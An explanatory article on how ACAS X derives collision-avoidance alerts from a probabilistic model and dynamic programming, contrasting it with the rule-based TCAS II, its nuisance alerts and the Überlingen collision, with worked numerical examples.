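# ACAS X as a precedent for alerts derived from a probabilistic model and tuned to reduce unnecessary warnings

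## Why did TCAS II alert pilots when there was no danger?

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks the traffic around an aircraft and tells the pilot how to avoid any other aircraft that comes dangerously close. Large airliners have carried TCAS II, the second type of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, since the early 1990s. In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Engineers had built TCAS II as a long list of hand-written rules. For ACAS X they instead wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft and pilots behave, assigned a large penalty to collisions and a small one to alerts, and had a computer find the advisory with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. They then adjusted the penalties until the results met their targets for safety, needless alerts and pilot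 acceptance.

Designers of other alarms, including those that use a learned model such as a neural network, must also balance missed dangers against needless warnings. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) recommends the field as a case study for safety-critical systems in general. Whether the ACAS X method would suit those systems depends partly on what was wrong with the TCAS II rules it replaced.

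### The last layer

Collision avoidance comes after several other protections. Airspace rules put eastbound and westbound traffic at different altitudes. Controllers then keep aircraft three to five miles apart laterally or 1,000 ft apart vertically, and in good visibility pilots may take over and avoid other aircraft by sight. TCAS II covers the final minute, when all of this may have failed, and it works without help from the ground. Congress required it on large passenger aircraft after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California, killed 82 people. Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transports now have about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. That rate is nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970, though improved radar, procedures and training also contributed to the decline.

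TCAS II issues two kinds of alert. A traffic advisory (TA) points out another aircraft, the intruder, with the spoken words "traffic, traffic" and a yellow symbol on a display. It doesn't require a manoeuvre, but the pilot should look out of the window and get ready for one. A resolution advisory (RA) gives a vertical rate to fly or to avoid, with spoken words such as "climb, climb", and the pilot should disconnect the autopilot and comply. The TA comes 20 to 48 seconds before the projected collision and the RA 15 to 35 seconds before it, depending on altitude (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). RAs are always vertical because the antenna measures the intruder's bearing too imprecisely for the system to choose between a left and a right turn.

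Collisions are too rare to measure a system by, so engineers count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft come within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. They simulate many encounters, each lasting about a minute, in which aircraft pass close to each other, with and without the system. The risk ratio is the probability of an NMAC with the system divided by the probability without it, so lower is safer. In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) simulated 500,000 encounters generated from US radar statistics. For version 7.0 of TCAS II, they found a risk ratio of 0.016 when both aircraft carry the system and both pilots comply, and 0.12 when the other aircraft has no TCAS. The advisory itself causes some of the remaining NMACs, as the FAA acknowledges in its booklet on version 7.1.

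### Rules built on straight lines

Once a second, TCAS II updates its estimates of each nearby aircraft's range, altitude and speed. It then projects both aircraft forward in straight lines. The alert depends on time more than on distance, and engineers call the time in question tau:

tau (seconds) = 3600 × range (nautical miles) ÷ closing speed (knots)

Between 5,000 and 10,000 ft, the RA threshold for tau is 25 seconds, so an intruder closing at 480 knots reaches it 3.3 nautical miles away. A slowly converging aircraft could come very close without tau falling to 25 seconds. The designers therefore added a fixed range, 0.55 nautical miles in that altitude band, within which the range test succeeds even if the closing speed is low.

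The vertical test works the same way. It succeeds if the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude is under the threshold, or if their vertical separation is already under a fixed limit, which is 600 ft at altitudes up to 20,000 ft and 700 or 800 ft above that. TCAS II issues an RA only if both the range and vertical tests succeed. The TA has its own, wider limits, which are still listed unchanged in a 2024 FAA presentation.

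TCAS II then chooses a direction. It projects a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity up to 1,500 ft/min, while the intruder continues straight on. It picks whichever manoeuvre gives more vertical separation at the closest point, with a preference for not crossing the intruder's altitude. If the intruder also has TCAS, a data link makes sure that one aircraft goes up and the other down.

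TCAS II sets the strength of an advisory to disturb the flight as little as possible. It tests several vertical rates in the chosen direction and selects the smallest change that still gives the required separation, which is between 300 and 700 ft depending on altitude. In an example from Kuchar and Drumm, an aircraft descending at 1,000 ft/min needs 400 ft of separation. Slowing the descent to 500 ft/min is enough, so TCAS II advises that. If the intruder were 100 ft higher, the advisory would be "don't descend", and if it were 200 ft higher, "climb".

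### Two aircraft 500 ft apart

Suppose an airliner is flying level and westbound at 8,000 ft under instrument flight rules, on a controller's clearance. A small private aircraft is flying level in the same direction at 8,500 ft under visual flight rules, its pilot keeping clear of other aircraft by eye. US rules prescribe these altitudes for the two flights, and 500 ft is legal separation. As the airliner catches up to pass underneath, the range test succeeds. Neither aircraft is changing altitude, so the time to the same altitude never runs down, but their 500 ft separation is below the fixed threshold of 600 ft, so TCAS II issues an RA.

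At this altitude the RA must provide 350 ft of separation. Level flight already provides 500 ft, so the weakest sufficient advisory is not to climb. The pilot hears "monitor vertical speed" and changes nothing. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) explains that the designers intended this. If an aircraft 500 ft overhead suddenly descends at 1,500 ft/min, it covers the gap in 20 seconds, and the pilot needs five of those seconds to react. Lowering the alert threshold to 450 ft would eliminate the nuisance alert but also remove much of that margin.

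Straight-line projection causes another kind of unnecessary alert. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min toward an assigned altitude 1,000 ft below level traffic. The pilot intends to level off there, but TCAS II has no access to the clearance. With a 25-second threshold, the vertical test is met when the gap is 1,250 ft, while the aircraft still has 250 ft to climb. At 1,500 ft/min, the test would be met only at 625 ft, or at the fixed 600 ft, and the aircraft never gets that close. Official guidance therefore advises pilots to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 ft/min near the assigned altitude. The FAA reports that most pilots do not follow such advice; autopilots fly the last stretch faster to save fuel, and airlines are reluctant to interfere with them.

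### What the radars recorded

When an aircraft has an RA, its transponder reports it to suitable ground radars, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the FAA, collects the reports. Using more than four years of US data, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) attributes 51% of RAs to visual 500 ft separation, 15% to airport traffic patterns, 12% to approaches to parallel runways and 6% to controlled 1,000 ft separation. The remaining 16% covers all other RAs, including most of those the system exists to give. Some RAs in the four named categories are also justified, because pilots and controllers occasionally make mistakes during normal procedures.

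The parallel-runway figure has the same kind of cause as the 500 ft figure. Some parallel runways are closer together than the fixed range in the logic, so two aircraft landing side by side can trigger an RA even when both are correctly positioned and their pilots can see each other.

Olszta and Olson used a program to sort 36,689 RAs from 2008 and 2009 in the Boston, Philadelphia, New York, Dallas and Southern California areas by vertical separation and by whether each aircraft was level or levelling off. About 66% involved 500 ft spacing and 7% involved 1,000 ft spacing. The 66% is probably higher than the 51% above because traffic patterns also tend to keep jets 500 ft above piston aircraft, and sorting by spacing puts those RAs in the same group. Above 18,000 ft, where the rules forbid visual flight, no RAs came from 500 ft spacing and 71% came from 1,000 ft level-offs. The alerts varied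 with the spacing procedures, which suggests that danger was not causing them.

When both aircraft were level and 500 ft apart, 90% of the encounters produced only a preventive advisory, which requires no change of flight path. The researchers think the extra awareness may even help, and they did not conclude that TCAS II was broken. That is a fair defence of the design, but 15% of the resolution advisories at 500 ft and 1,000 ft spacing were orders to climb or descend, some of them probably because intruders reported their altitude in coarse 100 ft steps. By the researchers' totals, that is roughly 4,000 such orders in five areas.

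Kuchar and Drumm warn that needless alerts may teach crews to distrust the system. In their recordings from Boston in 2005 and 2006, only 13% of pilots responded to a climb RA with the speed and strength assumed in the logic. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved the opposite way. Some of the pilots in this last group had the intruder in sight and judged the RA unnecessary, quite possibly correctly, so the figures do not prove that nuisance alerts caused pilots to disobey.

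Under the same rules, resolution advisories (RAs) were about a tenth as common in European terminal airspace as around Boston, according to AeroSafety World's *Separation Anxiety* (2009). The article also reports that nearly two-thirds of all European RAs were instructions to adjust vertical speed, mainly when an aircraft was levelling off 1,000 ft above or below another.

### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, after errors at an air traffic control centre, a DHL Boeing 757 and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 were on a collision course at 36,000 ft near Überlingen, Germany. Both carried TCAS II. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Before the controller had finished speaking, TCAS II issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL pilots followed the TCAS II instruction and the Russian pilots followed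 the controller, so both aircraft descended. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft.

A reversal, which switches an RA between climb and descend during the encounter, might have saved them. Kuchar and Drumm explain why TCAS did not issue one. Version 7.0 allowed a reversal only if the aircraft with the lower transponder address triggered it, the two aircraft were at least 100 ft apart vertically, and projections showed that the current RA would fail and the opposite RA would work. The Tupolev had the lower address. Its computer assumed that it was climbing as instructed, when it was actually descending, and so projected adequate separation until the last few seconds. If the DHL aircraft had had the lower address, its computer would have projected the collision, but the 100 ft condition would still have blocked a reversal because the two aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each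 other's altitude throughout.

Katz and colleagues blame TCAS II's deterministic logic, which predicts a single future and assumes the pilot will comply. In Lincoln Laboratory's simulations of European airspace, the risk ratio was about 0.02 when both pilots complied and 0.23 when one did not respond. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that failures to reverse like the one at Überlingen occurred more than fifty times a year in Europe and could be expected to cause a collision there every four years.

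A deterministic rule can, however, check whether the pilot is obeying the RA. Eurocontrol proposed one that projects the aircraft's actual vertical rate, instead of assuming compliance, when its recent motion contradicts the RA. With this rule, and without the 100 ft condition, TCAS II would have issued a reversal at Überlingen whichever aircraft had priority. But for repairs of this kind, somebody has to think of each departure from the assumptions in advance or learn of it from an accident.

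### Nearly six years for two changes

European modelling had exposed the reversal fault in early 2000, and the fault occurred in flight in a near-collision over Japan in January 2001. The repair, CP112E, was proposed in 2004, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018). The standard for version 7.1, which includes the repair, was approved in June 2008, and the FAA expected the first units to fly in 2010 or 2011. The other main change in version 7.1 was to replace the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because some pilots had responded to the old wording by climbing or descending faster when they should have slowed their climb or descent. Development and validation took nearly six years, according to Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson (2013) in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable Operational Performance*.

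Revising TCAS II took time because engineers had to find out what else each change would do. In a large set of if-then rules, a new condition can shift both the collision risk and the alert rate in ways that nobody can predict by reading the rules. For example, the new "Level off" instruction is often stronger than the situation needs, so the FAA expected somewhat larger departures from assigned altitudes. Engineers had to make sure that these would not push an aircraft toward a third one near a busy airport. In the fourth major safety study of the revision, Espindle and colleagues recreated recorded Boston encounters and found no such case. The new version lowered the risk ratio from 0.0161 to 0.0159 when both pilots complied, and from 0.0985 to 0.0961 when one pilot did not respond.

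These changes did not address the unnecessary alerts, which earlier versions had tried to reduce. A 1993 version targeted alerts at low altitude and during level-offs, and version 7.0 added a filter for intruders that would pass well to the side. The FAA acknowledges in its booklet that the remaining conflicts with air traffic procedures would persist after version 7.1, and it looks to better airspace design and pilot training to lessen them. Holland and colleagues report that more than 80% of alerts still came from normal operations. They also write that the rules were so closely tied to one kind of surveillance and one set of airspace procedures that changing either would mean repeating the whole development process. With ACAS X, engineers change the model or its penalties for undesirable outcomes, and a computer derives new advisories. ACAS X alerts less often than TCAS II in its developers'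 simulations.

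## How is an alert derived from a probabilistic model?

Once a second, ACAS X looks up the expected penalty for each advisory it could give, including the option of giving none, and picks the option with the lowest. Engineers compute the lookup table from the model and the penalties long before the flight.

### Predicting where the other aircraft will go

In the earlier example, a small aircraft flies level 500 ft above an airliner. The straight-line prediction of TCAS II shows no danger, so the designers compensated by enlarging the zone that counts as a conflict. A worst-case prediction assumes that the small aircraft will dive into the airliner's path if it can. It nearly always can, so a system that works this way alerts too often. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, use a probabilistic prediction, which weights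 every path the aircraft might take by its likelihood, so a sudden dive counts only in proportion to its probability.

A system that estimates the probability of collision still needs a rule for when to alert. Several research groups designed systems that alert once the probability passes a threshold. In their 2011 conference paper *Partially-Controlled Markov Decision Processes for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos object that this rule ignores what the system could gain by waiting. A second later, the system will have a new measurement and another chance to decide, and it may know better which way to send the pilot.

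Winder and Kuchar (2004), in *Hazard Avoidance Alerting with Markov Decision Processes*, the report version of Winder's MIT doctoral thesis, had already included the option of alerting later in the calculation. They treated alerting as a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model of making decisions step by step when chance partly determines what happens next. In their simplest example, two aircraft approach each other at 440 knots and one of them can climb. A safe passage without an alert is worth 1.1, a safe passage after an alert is worth 1, and a collision is worth 0. If the only choice were between alerting now and never, an alert that removed all danger would be the better choice once the risk without it exceeded one in eleven. To account for the option of alerting later, Winder and Kuchar calculated backwards from the moment of passing. For aircraft at the same altitude, climbing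 became the better choice at 11,000 ft apart, about 15 seconds before the collision.

They also tested their logic with an intruder that might either level off safely or keep descending, which is much the same ambiguity that triggers TCAS II alerts during level-offs. They concluded that their logic could do at least as well as logics designed by existing methods, both in preventing collisions and in avoiding unnecessary alerts.

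Drones differ so much in size, agility and sensors that writing a collision avoidance system by hand for each combination would be hopeless, which gave engineers a practical reason to automate the design. In 2010, Temizer, Kochenderfer and colleagues described one approach in *Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft using Markov Decision Processes*. A computer generated the manoeuvres from models of the aircraft, the sensor and the intruder, using a cost function that weighed departures from the flight plan against collisions. It did the heavy computation beforehand, so the aircraft only had to carry out the finished strategy.

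The same year, MIT Lincoln Laboratory applied the idea to airliners with pilots. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, a study for the FAA's TCAS office, complained that TCAS II contained rules "whose justification has been lost". They proposed to score every encounter with one number:

cost = (1 if there is an NMAC) + λ × (1 if there is an alert)

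Here λ is the weight of an alert relative to an NMAC, and it is set to 0.1 in the illustrations. Earlier TCAS studies had measured the benefits and burdens of alerts but never combined them. The formula penalizes every alert, including the necessary ones, because once a pilot has manoeuvred, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Averaged over all encounters, the combined score equals the probability of an NMAC plus λ times the probability of an alert. Any logic that was equally safe but alerted less would have a lower average score. The logic with the lowest average score therefore gives the fewest alerts possible at its level of safety, provided that real aircraft behave like the model.

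### A collision in five levels

In a small invented example of the calculation, an aircraft's altitude relative to an intruder takes one of five levels, from −2 (well below) to 2 (well above). If the aircraft is at level 0 when the two meet, they collide, which carries a penalty of 1. Without an alert, the aircraft stays at the same level in each time step with probability 0.5 and moves up or down one level with probability 0.25 each. A "climb" advisory moves it up one level with probability 0.8 and leaves it at the same level with probability 0.2. A "descend" advisory moves it down one level with the same probabilities. Each time step under an advisory adds a penalty of 0.1.

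One step before the meeting, waiting at level 0 leads to a collision half the time, so its expected cost is 0.5. Climbing fails with probability 0.2, and the alert adds 0.1, for a total of 0.3. Climbing is better, so the expected cost of being at level 0 with one step left is 0.3. At level 1, the expected cost is 0.25 for waiting and 0.1 for climbing. At level 2, the intruder is out of reach, so waiting has an expected cost of 0.

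Now go back one more step. The costs just found already take the collision into account, so it's enough to average over them. At level 0:

waiting = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.20

climbing = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.24

Waiting is better. At level 1, waiting costs 0.125 and climbing 0.12, so there the system alerts.

| Level | One step left: wait | One step left: alert | Two steps left: wait | Two steps left: alert |
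|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

(Levels −1 and −2 mirror levels 1 and 2, with "descend" in place of "climb".)

It seems counterintuitive to alert the aircraft that is already off the collision course and not the other one. No threshold on the probability of collision could produce this result. Without any alerts, that probability is 0.375 from level 0 and 0.25 from level 1, so any threshold low enough to trigger an alert at level 1 would also trigger one at level 0.

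Waiting has the lower expected cost at level 0 because the aircraft may drift up or down, and the system can then send it further the same way. If the system had to commit now to waiting one step and then climbing, the expected cost would double to 0.40, because a quarter of the time the aircraft would drift down to level −1 and the climb would probably take it into the intruder. Alerting at once, with an expected cost of 0.24, would then be better. In the experiments in *Hazard alerting based on probabilistic models* (2012), the expected-cost method did better than thresholds when motion was highly random, which is when observing the aircraft again before choosing a direction should help most.

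Waiting is also risky. From level 0 it leaves a 10% chance of collision, compared with 4% for an immediate climb, and the system accepts the difference because alerts carry a high penalty in this example. If the penalty is 0.15 per step, waiting is better at level 1 too, with an expected total penalty of 0.1625 compared with 0.18 for climbing. If it is less than 0.06, the system climbs immediately even at level 0. The odd pattern of alerting at level 1 but not at level 0 therefore appears only within a range of penalties, so whoever sets the penalty also decides how the system behaves.

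### Five variables and a list of penalties

For airliners, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos describe an encounter with five variables, each restricted to a grid of values.

| Variable | Values on the grid |
|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the own aircraft | 21, from −1,000 to 1,000 ft |
| Own vertical rate | 21, from −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min |
| Intruder's vertical rate | 21, from −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min |
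| Time until the aircraft are closest horizontally | 41, from 0 to 40 seconds |
| Current advisory and time until the pilot acts on it | 23 |

Multiplying these gives 8.7 million states. In an MDP, the current state must include everything that affects what happens next, so that the calculation can ignore the past. The list includes the advisory because a pilot who heard "descend" four seconds ago is about to push the nose down.

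The model's possible actions are to issue, change or end an advisory, or to do nothing. The first advisory is to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/min or more. The system can later strengthen it to 2,500 ft/min, reverse it or end it, and can weaken a strengthened advisory. The pilot in this early model responds to a first advisory exactly as TCAS II assumes, after five seconds, and to any later one after three seconds, accelerating at a third of gravity. The model omits mild advisories such as "don't climb", although TCAS II issues nothing stronger in most encounters between level aircraft 500 ft apart, so the two systems' alert counts can't be compared directly. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS X version for airliners has the same vertical advisories as TCAS II.

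Every second, the model gives any aircraft whose pilot isn't following an advisory a random vertical acceleration, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 3 ft/s². To shorten the calculation, five sample cases replace the full curve. In one case, which has a weight of one third, neither aircraft accelerates. In each of the other four, which have a weight of one sixth each, one of the two aircraft accelerates either up or down. The aircraft rarely end up on a grid point, so the calculation splits the probability between neighbouring points. For example, a relative altitude of 130 ft counts as 70% at 100 ft and 30% at 200 ft.

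Taken at face value, the model's bell curve gives two level aircraft 500 ft apart about a 3% chance of an NMAC if they pass each other 20 seconds later. Real aircraft hold their altitude far better than the modelled ones, which have no tendency to return to it. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos note that radar data could provide a better estimate of the curve's spread. Like TCAS II, the model doesn't include clearances, so any reduction in alerts when an aircraft is levelling off has to come from weighing the likely paths and waiting longer to alert.

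The penalties are 1 for an NMAC, 0.01 for an alert, 0.009 for strengthening an advisory and 0.01 for reversing it. Each second without an advisory adds a reward of 0.0001, which favors ending an advisory once the danger is over. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose these values "somewhat arbitrarily", apart from making the penalty for an alert small compared with that for an NMAC. Ignoring the small reward, an alert reduces the expected penalty if it lowers the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point.

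A later version reduced the penalty for an alert to 0.001 and left the credit unchanged. An advisory that lasts 20 seconds then forgoes 0.002 in credits, twice the penalty for issuing it, so the credit had become one of the more important values on the list despite being the smallest. People are bad at judging how large such values should be relative to one another. The 2010 study by Kochenderfer and colleagues suggests that designers could instead decide how safe the system must be and then search for the alert penalty that achieves that level of safety.

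### Filling in the table

The computer fills in the real table in the same way as the five-level one. Let k be the number of seconds left, s the present state and a an advisory. The expected cost of giving that advisory is

Jₖ(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) × Jₖ₋₁(s′)

C(s, a) is the immediate penalty. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that state s′ follows one second later, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Jₖ₋₁(s′) is the expected penalty for the best advisory in that next state, which the computer calculated in the previous round. The computer starts from J₀, which is 1 for an NMAC and 0 for anything else, and works backwards one second at a time. An NMAC here means less than 100 ft of vertical separation at the closest point. On a grid with 100 ft spacing, only a relative altitude of zero qualifies, as in the five-level case.

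This procedure, called dynamic programming, avoids listing the possible flight paths. With three possible moves per step, 40 steps allow about 12 quintillion sequences of moves, but the backward calculation on five levels needs only 200 entries, one for each level at each step. In their 2012 article, Kochenderfer and colleagues put the full problem at up to 10 million states. An ordinary desktop computer solved it in about 10 minutes and produced a table of about 300 MB. They say such a computation wasn't feasible when engineers first developed TCAS.

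The method's weakness is that every new variable multiplies the size of the table. Adding a second intruder's altitude and vertical rate on the same grid would make the table 441 times as large.

The finished logic table holds the expected cost of every available advisory in every state. Storing only the best advisory would take less space, but the system needs the costs because real aircraft are almost always between grid points, and costs can be averaged in a way that "climb" and "descend" cannot. The system interpolates the costs first, then picks the advisory with the lowest. It also averages costs over several possible states when the intruder's position is uncertain. A lookup takes less than a millisecond. Engineers can upload a revised table to the aircraft without changing the manufacturers' code.

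In one simulated head-on encounter, the intruder was climbing at about 1,100 ft/min. Fifteen seconds in, the expected costs were 0.012 for "descend", 0.013 for silence and 0.020 for "climb". The system advised a descent and later strengthened it, and the aircraft passed 396 ft apart. In the same encounter, TCAS II version 7.1 had, 11 seconds earlier, advised a climb. It then reversed the advisory, and the aircraft passed 94 ft apart.

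Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated a million head-on encounters, set up so that about 13% would end within 100 ft if nobody did anything. The new logic allowed 3 NMACs, compared with 169 for TCAS II, and alerted in 690,406 encounters, compared with 994,317. It issued far fewer reversals (9,569, down from 197,315) but more than twice as many strengthenings (92,946, up from 40,470). However, the simulated aircraft moved according to the same model used to compute the logic's table, so a good result was to be expected and is weak evidence about real airspace.

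### Adding turns without adding variables

In a head-on encounter at constant speed, the time to closest approach counts down steadily. Real aircraft turn, so the system can't be sure when or whether they will be close horizontally. Adding the horizontal positions and speeds to the grid would have taken more than a terabyte.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos avoided this by splitting the problem. Resolution advisories are purely vertical, so they assumed that an advisory has no effect on how either aircraft moves horizontally. One table then holds the vertical costs for each number of seconds left. A separate table covers 730,000 combinations of range, relative speed and direction. For each, it lists the probability that the intruder first comes within 500 ft horizontally after 0 seconds, 1 second, 2 seconds and so on up to 39. The remaining probability belongs to the case where it doesn't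 come that close in this period. In flight, the system combines the two:

expected cost of an advisory = Σ (probability that k seconds are left) × (its vertical cost with k seconds left)

One more term covers the case where the intruder stays away. The two tables together take about 500 MB.

The split also handles intruders that will pass well to the side, for which TCAS II needed a hand-written filter. The model treats such an intruder as most likely to stay away, so the expected penalty for not alerting is lower. In one example, dividing the range by the closing speed, roughly as TCAS II does, gave a single estimate of about 22 seconds, while the probability table gave a 40% chance that the intruder wouldn't come within 500 ft horizontally in the next 40 seconds or so.

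A second set of a million simulated encounters shows how much this matters.

| Logic | NMACs | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | 101 | 994,640 |
| New vertical table, single estimate of time left | 1 | 939,745 |
| New vertical table, probabilities for time left | 2 | 540,113 |

Nearly all of the improvement in safety came with the vertical table, and most of the reduction in alerts came from treating the time left as uncertain. The test encounters again followed the model's own random accelerations, this time horizontally as well, and nearly all put the aircraft close to a collision course. A good system should give no alert in most encounters in ordinary traffic, but this test contained few encounters of that kind.

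### The notch and the silence

The table contains millions of expected costs, too many to check by reading, so the researchers plot slices of it. The horizontal axis shows the time left, the vertical axis shows the relative altitude, and the colour shows the best advisory. If both aircraft are level and the system hasn't alerted yet, the plot is symmetrical. The system tells the pilot to descend if the intruder is slightly above and to climb if it is slightly below, and it gives no alert if the intruder is far enough away.

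The edge of the coloured area, where alerts begin, has a notch in the middle because the system waits longer when the two aircraft are at almost the same altitude than when they are a little apart. The five-level case has the same shape. With two steps left, the system waits at level 0 but alerts at level 1, and with one step left it alerts at both. Waiting can reveal whether the intruder will end up above or below before the system commits the pilot to a manoeuvre. The real model also penalises reversals, which makes choosing a direction early riskier still.

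Kochenderfer and colleagues report in their 2012 article that the notch surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. TCAS II has no such delay, although one of its rules can hold back an advisory if waiting might avoid an altitude crossing.

If the own aircraft is already climbing at 1,500 ft/min, the picture is no longer symmetric. For some positions the best advisory is to climb even though the intruder is above, because the pilot doesn't have time to stop the climb and pass below, and it is safer to keep climbing and pass above. Other slices show what to do after an advisory. For example, if the system told a climbing pilot two seconds ago to descend, it may now continue, cancel, strengthen or reverse that advisory, depending on where the intruder has gone.

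On the left, where a collision is imminent, the system gives no alert in the last five seconds, even to aircraft at the same altitude. The pilot in the model takes exactly five seconds to respond, so an alert in that period can't change the outcome and only adds its own penalty. The five-level case behaves the same way if the pilot needs one step to react. With one step left at level 0, the penalty would be 0.6 with an alert and 0.5 without one, so the system gives no alert even though the pilot has a 50% chance of colliding.

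This arithmetic is correct, but a real pilot might react in two seconds. The engineers corrected the assumption of a fixed delay. Their model for ACAS X assigns some probability to a wide range of delays, including short ones, so a late alert has some chance of helping.

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos found another false assumption that affected the same corner of the picture. The calculation stopped as soon as the intruder came within 500 ft horizontally. Aircraft that meet head-on are that close for about a second, but aircraft on nearly parallel courses can stay that close for much longer, and an advisory could still help them avoid a collision. They therefore let the calculation run for five more steps with the time left held at zero. In the new table, the alerts extended to the moment when the aircraft meet.

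## How does it decide when it is unsure where the other aircraft is?

The table gives the cost of each advisory in a known situation, but an aircraft in flight has only measurements, which contain errors. Katz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The intruder may suddenly descend, and the computer accounts for this uncertainty about the future when it fills in the table, long before the flight. The intruder may also not be where it appears to be, and ACAS X accounts for this uncertainty about the present in flight, when it reads the table.

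### From measurement to advisory

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos simulated a sensor like that of TCAS II, with a typical error of 50 ft in range and 10° in bearing. At three nautical miles, a 10° error places the intruder about 3,200 ft to one side of its true position, more than six times the horizontal limit for an NMAC. Altitude is much better known because the intruder's transponder reports it, usually in steps of 25 or 100 ft.

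Once a second, a tracking program predicts the intruder's current position from its previous estimate, then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. The result is a belief state, a set of possible situations with a probability for each. In the 2011 design, several weighted samples represent the intruder's horizontal position and motion. For altitude and vertical rate, the program keeps only the best estimate, which saves computing time and loses little.

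The belief state also includes whether the system's own pilot is following its advisory. Just after a "descend" advisory, one version of the model gives a probability of one in six that the pilot is already following it. The system then raises or lowers that probability based on the aircraft's measured vertical rate. At Überlingen, by contrast, TCAS II assumed that the Tupolev was climbing as advised.

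For each sample, the system looks up the cost of every advisory, interpolating between grid points. It then averages over the samples:

expected cost of an advisory = Σ (probability of the sample) × (table cost of the advisory in that sample)

Finally it adds any costs that apply only in flight, picks the advisory with the lowest total, and starts again a second later.

Only the tracking program accounts for sensor errors, so a new sensor generally needs a new tracker but not a new table. The FAA's *Concept of Operations for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2012) emphasizes that engineers could add satellite position broadcasts or cameras without rewriting the logic. However, if the new sensor is much worse than the old one, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos recommend lowering the penalty for alerts to keep the system as safe as before, which requires a new table.

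### Averages instead of a threshold

In the five-level example from the previous section, with two steps left and an alert penalty of 0.1, the system waits at level 0 and climbs at level 1. Suppose it can't tell whether it is at level 0 or level 1.

| Belief | Collision probability if it never alerts | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of climbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly level 0 | 0.375 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
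| Level 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.3125 | 0.1625 | 0.18 |
| Level 1 with probability 90% | 0.2625 | 0.1325 | 0.132 |
| Certainly level 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.12 |

When levels 0 and 1 are equally likely, waiting has the lower expected penalty, so the system gives no alert. A measurement that is nine times as likely at level 1 as at level 0 would raise the probability of level 1 to 90%, and climbing would then have the lower expected penalty, by 0.0005. Climbing becomes the better choice once the probability of level 1 passes eight ninths.

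A fixed threshold on the collision probability would alert in the wrong case. A threshold of 0.3 would trigger an alert for the even split, where another second may show which way to go, but not for the 90% belief. The FAA rejected thresholds for the new system, though it conceded that they may work well when sensors are accurate and aircraft hold their course.

Acting on the most likely position alone would be simpler still. If level 1 had a probability of 60%, such a system would climb, even though climbing has a higher average cost (0.168) than waiting (0.155). Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos worry more about the opposite mistake, in which the system ignores the danger because the aircraft is slightly more likely to be safe than not.

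### Perfect sight from the next second on

A decision problem in which the true state is hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Solving one exactly means finding the best action for every possible belief about the state, which nobody can do for a problem of this size. Averaging the table's costs is a shortcut called QMDP, after Q, the usual symbol for the value of an action in a given state. The table was computed as though the system would always know the state exactly, so QMDP accounts for the present uncertainty but assumes that it will vanish after one step.

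QMDP therefore never selects an action for the information it would provide. A drone with a forward-facing camera might benefit from turning slightly to bring an intruder into view. QMDP assigns no value to that benefit, because it assumes that the intruder's position will be known a second later anyway. In the MIT thesis *Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, Asmar (2013) calls the method a poor approximation for such problems. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos expect it to do little harm in an airliner, where climbing and descending provide the system with about equally good information.

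That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't address the fact that QMDP can overrate waiting. If the sensor fails in the earlier example, with an even split between levels 0 and 1, the system learns nothing before its last decision. The true expected cost is 0.275 for waiting and 0.22 for climbing at once, but QMDP would still wait because it estimates these costs at 0.1625 and 0.18. A working tracker gets a new measurement every second, so the real error is smaller. Its size depends on the sensor, which is presumably why a bad sensor calls for a lower alert penalty.

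Other researchers have tackled the hidden-state problem more directly. *Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance using Continuous-State POMDPs* (Bai, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) reports up to 70 times less collision risk than with earlier POMDP models. But the new models were also three-dimensional and continuous, while the earlier ones were two-dimensional and divided the state into a grid, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from better treatment of uncertainty.

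### What noise costs

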